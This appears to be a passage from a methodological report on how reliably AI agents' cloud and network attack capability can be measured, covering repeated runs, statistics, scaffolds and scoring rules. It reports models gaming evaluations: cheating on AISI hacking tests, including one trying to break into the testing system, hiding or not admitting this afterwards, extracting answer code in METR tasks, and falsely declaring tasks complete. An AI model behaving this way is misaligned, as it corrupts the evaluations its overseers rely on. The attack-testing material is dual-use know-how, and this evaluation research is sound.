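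Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't eliminate randomness between runs, even though the software then always picks the most likely token. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which requests they process together, and that can change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, had three models attempt 500 programming tasks ten times each, in two scaffolds and at two temperatures, one of them 0. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up, and a temperature of 0 didn't reliably narrow the gap.

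Small differences can grow because each token becomes part of the input for the next. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with a plan to "search" for a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second looked through a whole directory and solved the task.

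At Fernhill, one agent might look at the functions first and find the carelessly configured role within minutes, while another might start with the buckets and spend most of its budget reading file names. Some early choices can't be undone. If an agent overwrites the night-time function with code that breaks it, or deactivates Jonas's key by mistake, the rest of the run is lost however skilled the model is.

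Other differences between runs don't come from the model. The service providing the model may fail halfway through a run, or an earlier run may leave something behind that helps the next one. Both happened in the most extensive published study of repeated attacks.

### Erdem's 400 runs

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, May 2026) reports 100 runs for each of four models against the same virtual machine in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The machine had three deliberately weak services: a web shop with a database flaw, a remote login with an easy password, and a file server that let anyone in and held a file of passwords. The agents attacked over the network and never dealt with cloud identities or policies, so the study is evidence about their consistency but not about their skill with IAM.

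Every model had the same instructions and at most 25 steps. The scaffold also prompted the agents to move on when they repeated themselves or stayed too long in one phase of the attack, so the results reflect the models' performance with that help.

| Out of 100 runs | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breached all three services | 85 | 61 | 56 | 25 |
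| Breached two | 7 | 2 | 38 | 36 |
| Breached one | 0 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Breached none | 8 | 31 | 0 | 21 |
| *Why the other runs fell short* | | | | |
| Errors in the model's service | 0 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Declared the attack finished too early | 0 | 0 | 21 | 52 |
| Gave up within three steps | 8 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Reached the step limit | 7 | 0 | 23 | 3 |

The models failed in different ways. Qwen, an open-weight model that ran on local hardware, usually stopped after one or two services and reported the task as complete. GPT-4o-mini breached at least one service every time but often ran out of steps. Gemini exited early eight times, each time after a first scan suggested that the machine was off, although it was on and just didn't respond to one kind of test message. A scaffold that told the agent how many services remained might help Qwen a great deal but not Gemini.

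The ranking also depends on what counts as a breach. To breach the file server, an agent only had to list the files. Gemini went on to read the stolen passwords in 2% of its runs, GPT-4o-mini in 52% and Qwen in 60%. Gemini ranked as the most successful model, but it would have ranked last if a breach had required reading the passwords.

Erdem measured how varied each model's strategies were by counting the different sequences of attack phases it produced. GPT-4o-mini produced 98 in 100 runs, Qwen 69 and Gemini 48. Security software that recognises familiar sequences of steps would therefore have had few repeats to match with GPT-4o-mini. But longer runs can differ in more ways, and GPT-4o-mini averaged 24 steps against Gemini's 16.

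Claude's figure of 28 isn't comparable with the other models' figures. Erdem intended to run every model at a temperature of 0.3, but the setting was missing from the requests to Anthropic's service, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0. That would tend to make its runs more varied. The service errors made them more alike, because they cut many runs short at the same early point.

A model's first move seems to have shaped its later ones. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen usually began with the file server, found the passwords and tried them on the remote login in 49% and 57% of runs. Claude and Gemini usually began with the web shop and never reused a password. Erdem suspects that memory also played a part, because the scaffold kept Qwen's whole conversation but only the last ten messages for the models that ran as services. But memory can't be the full explanation, because the paper says GPT-4o-mini had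 the same ten-message limit as Claude and Gemini.

The runs weren't fully separate either. A tool that the agents used against the web shop saved its findings, and Erdem didn't clear them between runs, so 398 of the 400 runs could use findings from an earlier one. Erdem estimates that this saved 5 to 30 seconds per run and didn't change the number of steps. But a breach of the web shop counted when this tool reported the flaw, so the saved findings may also have made the breach easier. Keeping runs separate requires clearing saved findings from the attacker's machine as well as resetting the target.

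### The refusals that were service errors

An earlier draft of the study reported that Claude refused in 42% of its runs. Erdem checked the full logs and found that all 91 recorded refusals were the same message from Anthropic's service, saying that it was overloaded. The scaffold had labelled almost any error from that service as a refusal, and had ended the run if the error came after the first two steps.

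The timing supports the correction. The error messages arrived after an average of half a second, while Claude's real replies took between 2.2 and 5.0 seconds, so the service probably rejected the requests before they reached the model. In one run, Claude carried out four steps of the attack before the error appeared on the fifth. Other customers reported the same overload at the time.

According to the corrected logs, errors occurred in 42 of Claude's 100 runs. Claude breached all three services in three of those runs and in all 58 runs without an error. Erdem still treats the overall success rate of 61% as a fair estimate for comparing Claude with the other models, arguing that the errors had nothing to do with the model's behaviour. That argument would justify leaving the interrupted runs out, but not counting them as failures. 61% is far too low as a measure of Claude's skill, and Claude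 may well have been the most reliable of the four models.

Erdem ran all 100 Claude attempts in one night, and Claude's success rate against the web shop fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the second 50 as the overload grew. Alternating the four models over the whole 60 hours of testing would probably have exposed a smaller share of Claude's runs to the overload. It would also have let all four models attack the same machine. Instead, Claude and Qwen attacked one copy and the other two models attacked another.

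After the correction, the study contains no refusals. The instructions described the attack as an authorised security test and listed the phases to work through. If a model refused in the first two steps, the scaffold was set to send a second request that stressed the authorisation, so Erdem claims only that no refusal persisted after that request. The study had no comparison series without the claim of permission, so it can't show what these models would do for a thief who doesn't claim to have permission, as in the plan for Fernhill.

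### What 30 runs can show

Suppose one model takes over Fernhill's account in 18 of 30 runs and another in 12 of 30. The observed rates are 60% and 40%. Each model's true rate is the share of takeovers it would reach over a very large number of runs, and it could be well above or below the observed rate. A *95% confidence interval* gives a range of plausible true rates, calculated with a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments.

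The Wilson interval, which Erdem also uses, suits success rates well. For a success rate p in n runs, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 18 successes in 30 runs this gives about 42% to 75%, and for 12 it gives about 25% to 58%. The formula also behaves sensibly at the extremes. With no refusals in 100 runs, a simpler method would give an interval of exactly zero, while Wilson's runs from 0% to 3.7%. Even with Erdem's prompt, then, one of the models might refuse about once in 30 runs.

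The tester has to examine the difference between the two models directly, because two intervals can overlap slightly, as 42–75% and 25–58% do, even when the difference is real. If both models succeeded half the time, a gap of six or more successes would still occur in roughly 15% of such comparisons. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, so this one isn't significant.

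Before starting, the tester can work out how many runs a comparison needs. *Power* is the chance that the experiment detects a difference that really exists. For 80% power and the usual 5% threshold, the approximate number of runs per model is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If two models have true success rates of 60% and 40%, detecting the difference takes 7.85 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04, or about 95 runs for each model. If the rates are 60% and 50%, it takes about 385. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, so claims about small improvements in attack skill need much more evidence than most testers collect.

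Erdem recommends at least 30 runs per model and target, enough to tell a 50% success rate from 19%, and close to 100 for medium-sized differences. Even with 100 runs each, Claude's 61 successes and GPT-4o-mini's 56 are too close to separate, with intervals of 51–70% and 46–65%. These intervals account only for chance variation, not for the repeated service failures that disrupted some of Claude's runs. With only the 58 undisturbed runs, Claude's interval would be about 94–100%.

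### One success in several attempts

CyberPersistBench and the Linux tests by Probst and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. This measure is called *pass@k*, where k is the number of attempts. For one scenario with a success rate of p and independent attempts, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, by the same arithmetic as for repeated refusals. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed, or p^k.

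| Success rate in a single run | At least one success in three (pass@3) | Three successes in three (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 78% | 6% |
| 60% | 94% | 22% |

A tester with more than k runs should use all of them. To estimate pass@3 from 30 runs with 12 successes, the tester can count how many of the possible sets of three runs contain a success. Of the 4,060 possible sets, 816 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 816/4,060, or about 80%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this method is right on average over many experiments. Putting the observed 40% success rate into the simple formula gives 78%, and estimates made this way tend to be slightly too low.

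Pass@k is the right measure for an attacker who can easily retry and needs to succeed only once. For example, a thief who has copied a company's software can have an agent search it for flaws a hundred times without anyone noticing. The number of attempts tested should match the number the attacker could make, rather than the tester's budget. For this reason, *COGNITION* (2025), a study of AI systems that solve the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, limits the attacker to a fixed number of tries. It separately tests whether an attacker can learn from failed tries, which the pass@k formula doesn't account for.

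The tester rebuilds the account between runs, but a thief attacking Fernhill would start a second attempt with whatever the first one broke or left behind. Every attempt also adds entries to the activity log, and Mara may deactivate the key after the first one. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, similarly notes that pass^k is a probability only if the attempts are independent and the conditions stay the same. The single-run rate is the better guide for a thief with one chance, and also for a criminal with keys to 1,000 similar companies, who could expect to take over about 100 of them at a rate of 10%.

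Pass@k also hides how unreliable a model is. In the table, the models with single-run rates of 40% and 60% are only 15 points apart with three attempts, and both score above 99% with ten. This matters most for defenders. If Mara uses an agent to check her account every month, she needs one that finds the hole every time.

Current models with similar single-run scores can differ in how much they gain from repeated attempts. In *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026), agents tried to find and repair planted flaws in 250 software projects, with four attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 64% of single attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 67%. Astra repaired 138 projects every time and another 44 only some of the time, while Opus repaired 132 every time and another 66 some of the time. Opus therefore repaired 79% of the projects at least once in four attempts (pass@4), compared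 with 73% for Astra. Attempts stopped by a safety filter counted as failures, so inconsistent guardrails may explain some of the mixed results.

### The same total from different runs

In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) provide a clear case of pass@k hiding a difference in attacks. They ran each agent three times on each of 30 web hacking challenges. Three of the agents used GPT-5 in increasingly complex scaffolds. The first was a single agent, the second added an evaluator that could send back a poor step before it ran, and the third also had a planner that explored the website and drew up a plan.

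| Scaffold | Solved at least once | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 19 | 12 | 45 |
| With evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 |
| With evaluator and planner | 19 | 16 | 53 |

The scaffolds have identical pass@3 scores, so the difference between them appears only in the other two columns. Those columns suggest that the planner and evaluator made the agent more consistent without letting it solve more challenges. The evidence is thin, because the whole difference comes from a handful of challenges with three runs each, but it points the same way in both columns.

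Bouchari and colleagues also ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, but only once per challenge because of usage limits. It solved 19 of the 30, and they call its performance comparable to that of their own agents. The comparison is unfair to Claude Code, because two more attempts at each challenge could have raised its total but not lowered it. The GPT-5 agents averaged between 15 and 18 solved challenges per attempt.

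Two passes with the same total can also differ in which challenges the agent solved. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 twice through the full set of 104 challenges from which Bouchari and colleagues took their 30. It solved 70 each time, but only 59 of these were solved in both passes, and 81 were solved in at least one. A company using a single pass to find its weak spots would have missed 11 that the other pass found.

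### More runs or more scenarios

The best GPT-5 agent succeeded in 53 of 90 runs, or 59%. If it had had a 59% chance on every challenge, it would have solved about 28 of the 30 within three attempts. It solved 19, because its chance was close to 100% on many challenges and close to zero on others. More attempts could not have fixed some of the failures, because the scaffold had no web browser, which one type of attack required, and couldn't do two things at once, which another required. Because success rates can vary this much, a tester should calculate pass@k for each scenario and then take the average, instead of putting the overall success rate into the formula.

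The same differences between scenarios limit what repeated runs can show. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model can take over small companies' cloud accounts in general, and picks M scenarios at random from all such accounts, with N runs of each. Milletarì and Kundu split the uncertainty of the average success rate into two parts:

variance = τ²/M + q/(M × N)

Here τ² measures how much the true success rates differ between scenarios, and q measures how much the results vary between runs of the same scenario. Adding runs per scenario shrinks only the second part, while adding scenarios shrinks both.

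Suppose the true rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes τ² 1/12 and q 1/6. The *standard error*, the square root of the variance, is the typical distance between the tester's estimate and the right answer:

| How the tester spends 100 runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 scenario, 100 runs | 29 percentage points |
| 10 scenarios, 10 runs each | 10 points |
| 20 scenarios, 5 runs each | 8 points |
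| 100 scenarios, 1 run each | 5 points |

Running a single scenario many times gives a very precise estimate of its success rate but almost no information about other scenarios. Even a million runs would leave the standard error of the average success rate across scenarios at 29 points.

Testers can easily make the mistake of treating repeated runs of one task as separate tasks, because doing so doesn't change the average success rate. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, and the average success rate was 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points. When they treated the 400 results as if they came from 400 separate tasks, it fell to 2.5 points, so a difference between two models could have looked well established when it wasn't.

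Running 100 scenarios once each gives the best estimate of the overall average, but it can't show whether the model solves half of the scenarios every time or all of them half the time. The difference matters to the owner of a targeted account. In the first case, the account is either safe from this model or certain to be breached. In the second, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get in. Running about 20 scenarios five times each is a reasonable compromise, and the tester can then spend extra runs on the few scenarios with mixed results.

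The scenarios also have to differ. Twenty copies of Fernhill with new names and the same carelessly configured role are closer to one scenario than to 20. The formula assumes that scenarios are chosen at random, but most testers pick them because they are easy to build or resemble a famous attack. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks. Erdem's 400 runs all attacked one machine with three very simple weaknesses, and Erdem says the most important next step is to test several targets.

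## Comparing one model with another

A tester can use repeated runs to measure how often one model takes over Fernhill's account under one set of conditions. To rank two models, the tester has to run both under the same conditions, which is only partly possible. For example, Erdem's four attackers ran at different temperatures and with different amounts of memory, and CyberPersistBench scored some agents on fewer tasks than others.

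### What has to match

| Condition | How far the tester can match it |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | Fully, by running every model in the same one, though it may suit one model better than another |
| Tools | Fully, including the programs the tester installs beforehand |
| Memory | Partly; the rule for dropping old messages can be the same, but models differ in how much text they can read at once |
| Budget | In steps or in money, but rarely in both |
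| Access tier | Often not at all, because each developer decides who gets fuller access and what it includes |
| Guardrail state | Partly with safeguards off; with safeguards on, the differences between developers are part of what the test measures |
| Model version and date | Mostly; the tester can ask for a dated version and alternate the models, but a provider may still change its service |
| Scenario version | Fully, with the same code, prompt and corrections for every model |

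Any condition that the tester can't match has to go into the report, so that readers can judge whether it explains the result.

Which scaffold to use depends on what the tester wants to compare. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends comparing models by running each one in several scaffolds. A tester comparing complete products can treat the scaffold as part of the product. A thief would use whichever combination of model and scaffold works best, so a test of the danger to Mara should include each model's strongest available scaffold.

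The scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found a gap of up to 28 percentage points between scaffolds for a single model on a set of general research questions. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The effect may therefore not shrink as models improve.

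Changing the scaffold can also change which model comes first. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* measured how closely the rankings from different scaffolds agreed. The agreement score, where higher means closer, ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. However, some apparent scaffold effects may be chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to four tasks out of 15, but the noise from a single trial was about two tasks.

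These studies cover ordinary work, but the scaffold also matters in safety tests. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary experiments by OpenAI on how often its models attack systems outside their task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI replaced its research set-up with the scaffold and instructions it uses in its products. The figure comes from the developer and applies to one evaluation. If it is roughly right, a tester who compares one company's product with another company's bare model could misjudge which is safer.

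Models can rank very differently under a budget in steps than under a budget in money. At advertised prices, $50 pays for about 40 full-length runs of The Last Ones with DeepSeek V4-Pro but less than one with Opus 4.5. The scaffold also affects cost. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that it changed the amount of text a model processed per solved task by up to 40 times, while success rates differed by no more than eight points. The tester should fix whichever budget would limit the attacker and report the other.

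Access is harder to match. Sol's success rate on Cybench rose from 9% to 87% after Kassianik and colleagues passed OpenAI's identity check, and another developer's check may have a larger or smaller effect. "Safeguards off" can also mean different things. OpenAI gave METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one. Another developer might switch off its classifiers but leave the refusal training in place.

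The wording of the task is part of the scenario version. In *AI Agents vs Humans*, when the security company Wiz gave agents a whole web domain to search instead of a single target, they found fewer flaws and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. A tester who improves the prompt halfway through a comparison therefore has to rerun the models that used the old one.

### Booz Allen's index

In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen, an American consulting and defence technology company, tried to compare models without the scaffold affecting the results. Each of 18 models controlled an attacker's machine and issued commands one at a time, with no predefined set of tools and no additional scaffolding. The target was a defended company network running Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and computers.

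The attack score measures how far a model got through seven stages, from scanning the network to controlling it, with and without a stolen credential. Booz Allen checked each stage against network traffic and security logs. A second score measures how well the model found flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. The index is the average of the two. These are some of the results:

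| Model | Finding flaws | Attack | Index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | 1 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | 36 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 23 | 45 | 34 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 | 15 |

Mythos gained administrator control of the network in every attempt that began with a stolen credential. It was also the only model to do so without one.

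Booz Allen then reports that Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos when Sonnet ran in an attack scaffold. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes this as software closing a 67-point gap, the difference between Mythos's index of 80 and Sonnet's 13. But Booz Allen doesn't publish a score for Sonnet in the scaffold, and half of the index measures finding flaws, where Sonnet scored zero. If the scaffold raised Sonnet's attack score to 86 and left its flaw-finding score at zero, its index would be 43, still 37 points behind Mythos. To close the gap, the scaffold would also have to make Sonnet as good as Mythos at finding flaws.

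The comparison is also uneven, because Sonnet had a scaffold and Mythos didn't. Mythos might have pulled ahead again with the same scaffold. The result is still a useful warning that a model's low score without a scaffold is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with it, but it doesn't show that the two models are equally skilled.

Booz Allen also found that one OpenAI model refused a task that required stealth, while its "cyber-tuned sibling" carried it out. The Next Web says the first model refused because it had no credentials, but the refusal that Booz Allen quotes cites stealth, evading defences and stealing credentials. Booz Allen takes this as evidence that guardrails aren't a fixed property of a model, which may be true, but the example compares two different models. If they were the two OpenAI models in the ranking, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber, they belong to different generations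 and one has special training for security work. A cleaner test would use one model and change only the access tier or the wording of the task.

The refusal also makes the ranking harder to interpret. Booz Allen doesn't report how many runs ended in refusals, so a model's attack score may partly reflect its guardrails. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026, updated 28 October) is clearer about refusals. It ranks 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 first, and puts an asterisk beside those that refused to attack without special authorisation from their provider. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused because Booz Allen lacked this authorisation or the provider didn't offer it, so their ranks depend partly on what access Booz Allen could get.

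Booz Allen says it repeated every test but doesn't report the number of runs or confidence intervals. The three-point gap between Grok-4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may be due to chance, but Mythos's 31-point lead probably reflects a real difference. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest. As The Next Web points out, it published the index alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, and nobody has independently verified its claim that its methods reduce attackers' success by more than 95%.

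### Wiz's cloud challenges

Wiz, a cloud security company, varied the model and the scaffold separately. Its benchmark began with 257 challenges, 20 of them about the cloud. Three scaffolds (Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode) each ran eight models, and Codex ran only GPT-5.2, for a total of 25 pairings.

In Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena*, each pairing of model and scaffold had three attempts at every challenge, and Wiz kept the best one. Challenges had no time limit. The scaffolds kept their built-in tools, and Wiz installed the same security and cloud programs for all of them. A program checked the answers, which in the cloud challenges were secret strings. The agents had no internet access, so they presumably attacked local imitations of cloud services, in which case the scores depend on how well those imitations copied the real permission systems.

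By August 2026 the table in Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* had grown to 35 pairings. These are the success rates on the 20 cloud challenges for seven of the models:

| Model | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 25% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35% | 35% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 40% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% | 30% | 10% |
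| Grok 4 | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 0% | 5% |

Gemini 3 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by 15 points in Gemini CLI but lost by 15 points in OpenCode. In Google's and Anthropic's scaffolds, the company's own models mostly scored higher than others. Across all categories, Gemini CLI averaged 39.9% with Gemini models and 18.8% with others, according to Wiz's *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark*. GPT-5.2 also did best in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, where it solved 10% of the cloud challenges.

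Each cloud challenge is worth five percentage points, so these gaps rest on very few challenges. The largest is for Gemini 3 Pro, which solved eight challenges (40%) in Gemini CLI and three (15%) in OpenCode. Even if those eight included all three that it solved in OpenCode, the evidence for a real difference would be only as strong as five coin flips all landing on the same side, which happens about 6% of the time. The pattern across models is more convincing. Of the ten models run in both Claude Code and OpenCode, eight had a higher cloud score in Claude Code and two scored the same in both.

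Wiz describes cloud exploitation as "still out of reach", which understates the best result, eight of 20 challenges solved. The models it tested are also no longer the strongest. When AISI tested its own AWS platform, every model it used found flaws worth fixing, although AISI described the models' different strengths instead of ranking them.

The overall ranking on Wiz's site needs care because the benchmark changed. The table now shows four categories, while the original overall scores averaged five. For Opus 4.8 and three of the other newer pairings, the "overall" figure repeats the score for finding flaws in code. That puts Opus 4.8 in eighth place with 39.2%. Averaging the four categories would give it 52.7%, just ahead of the 52.6% for Opus 4.6, which the site ranks first.

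### Successes won by cheating

A scoring program like Wiz's checks for the right string and may not detect how the agent got it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI, July 2026) examined how often models broke the rules of AISI's own hacking exercises. AISI defines cheating as reaching the goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intended to deceive.

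AISI ran each of five models 475 times, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. No prompt encouraged cheating, but all five models attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Some agents searched the internet for solutions, some attacked machines that weren't the target, and others probed the testing software for the answer. In one exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system.

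The figures count attempts to cheat, many of which may have failed. They are also lower bounds, because a language model searched the transcripts for cheating and may have missed some. If it recognised the methods of one company's models more easily than those of another's, the ranking could be wrong too. AISI says its staff check transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them.

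Asking the model afterwards is a poor substitute for that check, because the models didn't reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning didn't help much either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases, and in 40% of Sol's cases the reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action.

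At Fernhill, the tester needs a definition of cheating that suits a thief, who has no rules to follow. An unplanned route through the account's permissions counts as a success, because it would work against a real company with the same mistake in its permissions. Reading the secret string from the scaffold's files is cheating, because no real company would have those files. An attack on a stranger's cloud account might work in real life, but it goes outside the limits of the test, so the tester should count it as out of scope, not as a valid takeover.

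The rule for scoring cheating can matter more than the runs themselves. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated its time horizon in three ways:

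| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's skill, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without cheating. Leaving those runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that the estimate depends on. Counting them as successes gives credit for finding flaws in METR's test. METR says the scaffold's prompts and the tasks' wording may also affect how often a model cheats, so two testers could get different results even if they count cheating the same way.

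### Scoring by program or by language model

Programs are better for facts that can be checked in the account, such as whether the clean-up role added a label to Mara's user. They give the same answer every time and apply the same standard to every model. A language-model judge can assess things that are hard to check with code, such as whether the agent understood that it was leaving the permitted scope, but its errors may favour one of the models.

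*PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely such judges agree with people. A GPT-4.1 agent tried to take control of part of a practice Windows network, and the researchers kept the records of three attempts, averaging 138 tool calls each. Human experts and 13 models then answered the same yes-or-no questions about each attempt. The researchers scored the models by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a judge's positive answers that are right with the share of true positives it finds.

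Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to the experts, with an F1 of 0.83, while random answers scored 0.49. It cost about $9 per attempt, roughly a tenth of the estimated cost of a human expert. Claude scored 0.86 on whether the agent had reached its objectives, but only 0.50 on whether the agent had worked discreetly and within its instructions. GPT-4.1 scored 0.78 on the first kind of question and 0.88 on the second. A tester who picks a judge by its overall score could therefore choose one that is poor at judging whether an agent was discreet and followed its instructions.

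Some of the errors would matter at Fernhill. One user account on the practice network was out of bounds, and the agent sometimes attacked it. Several open-weight judges read only a few of the agent's actions, didn't see the account's name, and decided the agent had obeyed the rule. Other judges invented requirements or misunderstood security terms, and more specific questions fixed those errors. The study covers only three attempts, and current models may do much better than its old judges, but a tester should still compare any judge's answers with people's answers to the questions it will be used for.

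Even a shared judge doesn't make two tests comparable. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested three models on 12 office tasks that involved sensitive data, with ten runs per task. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, explain that both institutes used the same models, tasks, scoring criteria and judge, but built their test software separately. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, these were the shares of runs in which the agent did everything correctly:

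| Model | Singapore's software | Korea's software |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Model C | 50.0% | 43.3% |

Model B ranked first in Singapore and last in Korea. The two institutes used different tools, gave the simulated user a different part in the conversation and set different limits on run length. One allowed 60 steps and the other 150 messages, and a step can contain several messages. Chance may also have played a part, because the 60 runs per cell covered only six tasks. The tasks weren't attacks, but the result is a good reason not to combine two laboratories' figures into one ranking just because they used the same scenarios.

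An agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it, so it could look safe just because it is incompetent. In the study by Baek and colleagues, the judge marked such criteria as "not applicable", and the institutes left them out of the safety score but reported how many there were. On the Korean tasks, 19.1% of Model C's safety criteria were not applicable in Korea's software, compared with 2.5% in Singapore's. Guardrail tests have the same problem, so a tester at Fernhill should also report how many agents reached a step where a guardrail might have stopped them.

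### Four rates from the same 50 runs

Suppose Model A makes 50 attempts on Fernhill's account with safeguards on. The scoring program records 20 successes, but a review of the transcripts finds that the model cheated in five of those. A classifier blocked another ten attempts, service errors ended five, and the remaining 15 failed because the model lacked the skill.

| Rule | Calculation | Success rate |
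|---|---|---|
| Count every recorded success | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| Count cheating as failure | 15 of 50 | 30% |
| Also leave out the service errors | 15 of 45 | 33% |
| Also leave out the blocked runs | 15 of 35 | 43% |

The 40% figure is wrong for most purposes because it includes takeovers that wouldn't have worked against a real company. The 30% figure measures what the tester's attempts achieved, including the effect of a day of service problems at the provider. The 33% figure is the best estimate of what a thief could achieve with these guardrails in place when the service works properly. The 43% figure is closer to a measure of the model's skill.

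Suppose Model B makes 50 attempts and has 16 valid successes, with no cheating, blocks or errors. Its success rate is 32% under every rule. Model A's rate is eight percentage points higher under the first rule, two lower under the second, one higher under the third and 11 higher under the fourth. A developer who wanted a particular ranking could get it by choosing the rule after seeing the results, so the tester has to write the rule into the plan beforehand.

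In these 50 runs, Model A's guardrails stopped some attacks and Model B's stopped none, but the runs don't show which model is more skilled. Without guardrails or shortcuts, Model A's ten blocked runs and five cheating runs could each have succeeded or failed, so its success rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67% of the 45 runs that the service completed. Chance adds more uncertainty. If the true rates were 43% and 32%, the tester would need about 300 usable runs of each model to detect the difference reliably.

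### What another team needs to know

A reader can recalculate all four rates only if the report gives the counts. To repeat the comparison, another team also needs the conditions:

| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, or the file's hash for an open-weight model; dates of the runs; temperature and reasoning settings |
| Access and guardrails | Type of account, any identity checks, and which guardrails were on, off or unknown |
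| Scaffold | Name and version, full instructions, tools, memory rule, and what happens after an error or a refusal |
| Scenario | Version of the code, starting access, wording of the task, permitted targets, and any unplanned paths found later |
| Budget | Limits on steps, time and money, and how much of each the runs used |
| Results | Number of runs for each model and scenario, with a count for every kind of ending |
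| Scoring | The program's test for success, the definition of cheating, the judge's model and instructions, and its agreement with human readers |
| Interests | Who paid for the test, what the tester sells, and who could change or block the report |

METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example to follow for the last item. It states that OpenAI had to review and approve the text and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

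If the tester publishes the whole scenario, later models may learn the solution from it. The tester can instead publish a hash of the scenario's code and give the code only to teams that want to repeat the test. Those teams can use the hash to confirm that they have the same version, and should rerun at least one of the original models before adding a new one. If the original model's score has changed a lot, something in the set-up has probably changed, and the new model's score doesn't belong in the old ranking.
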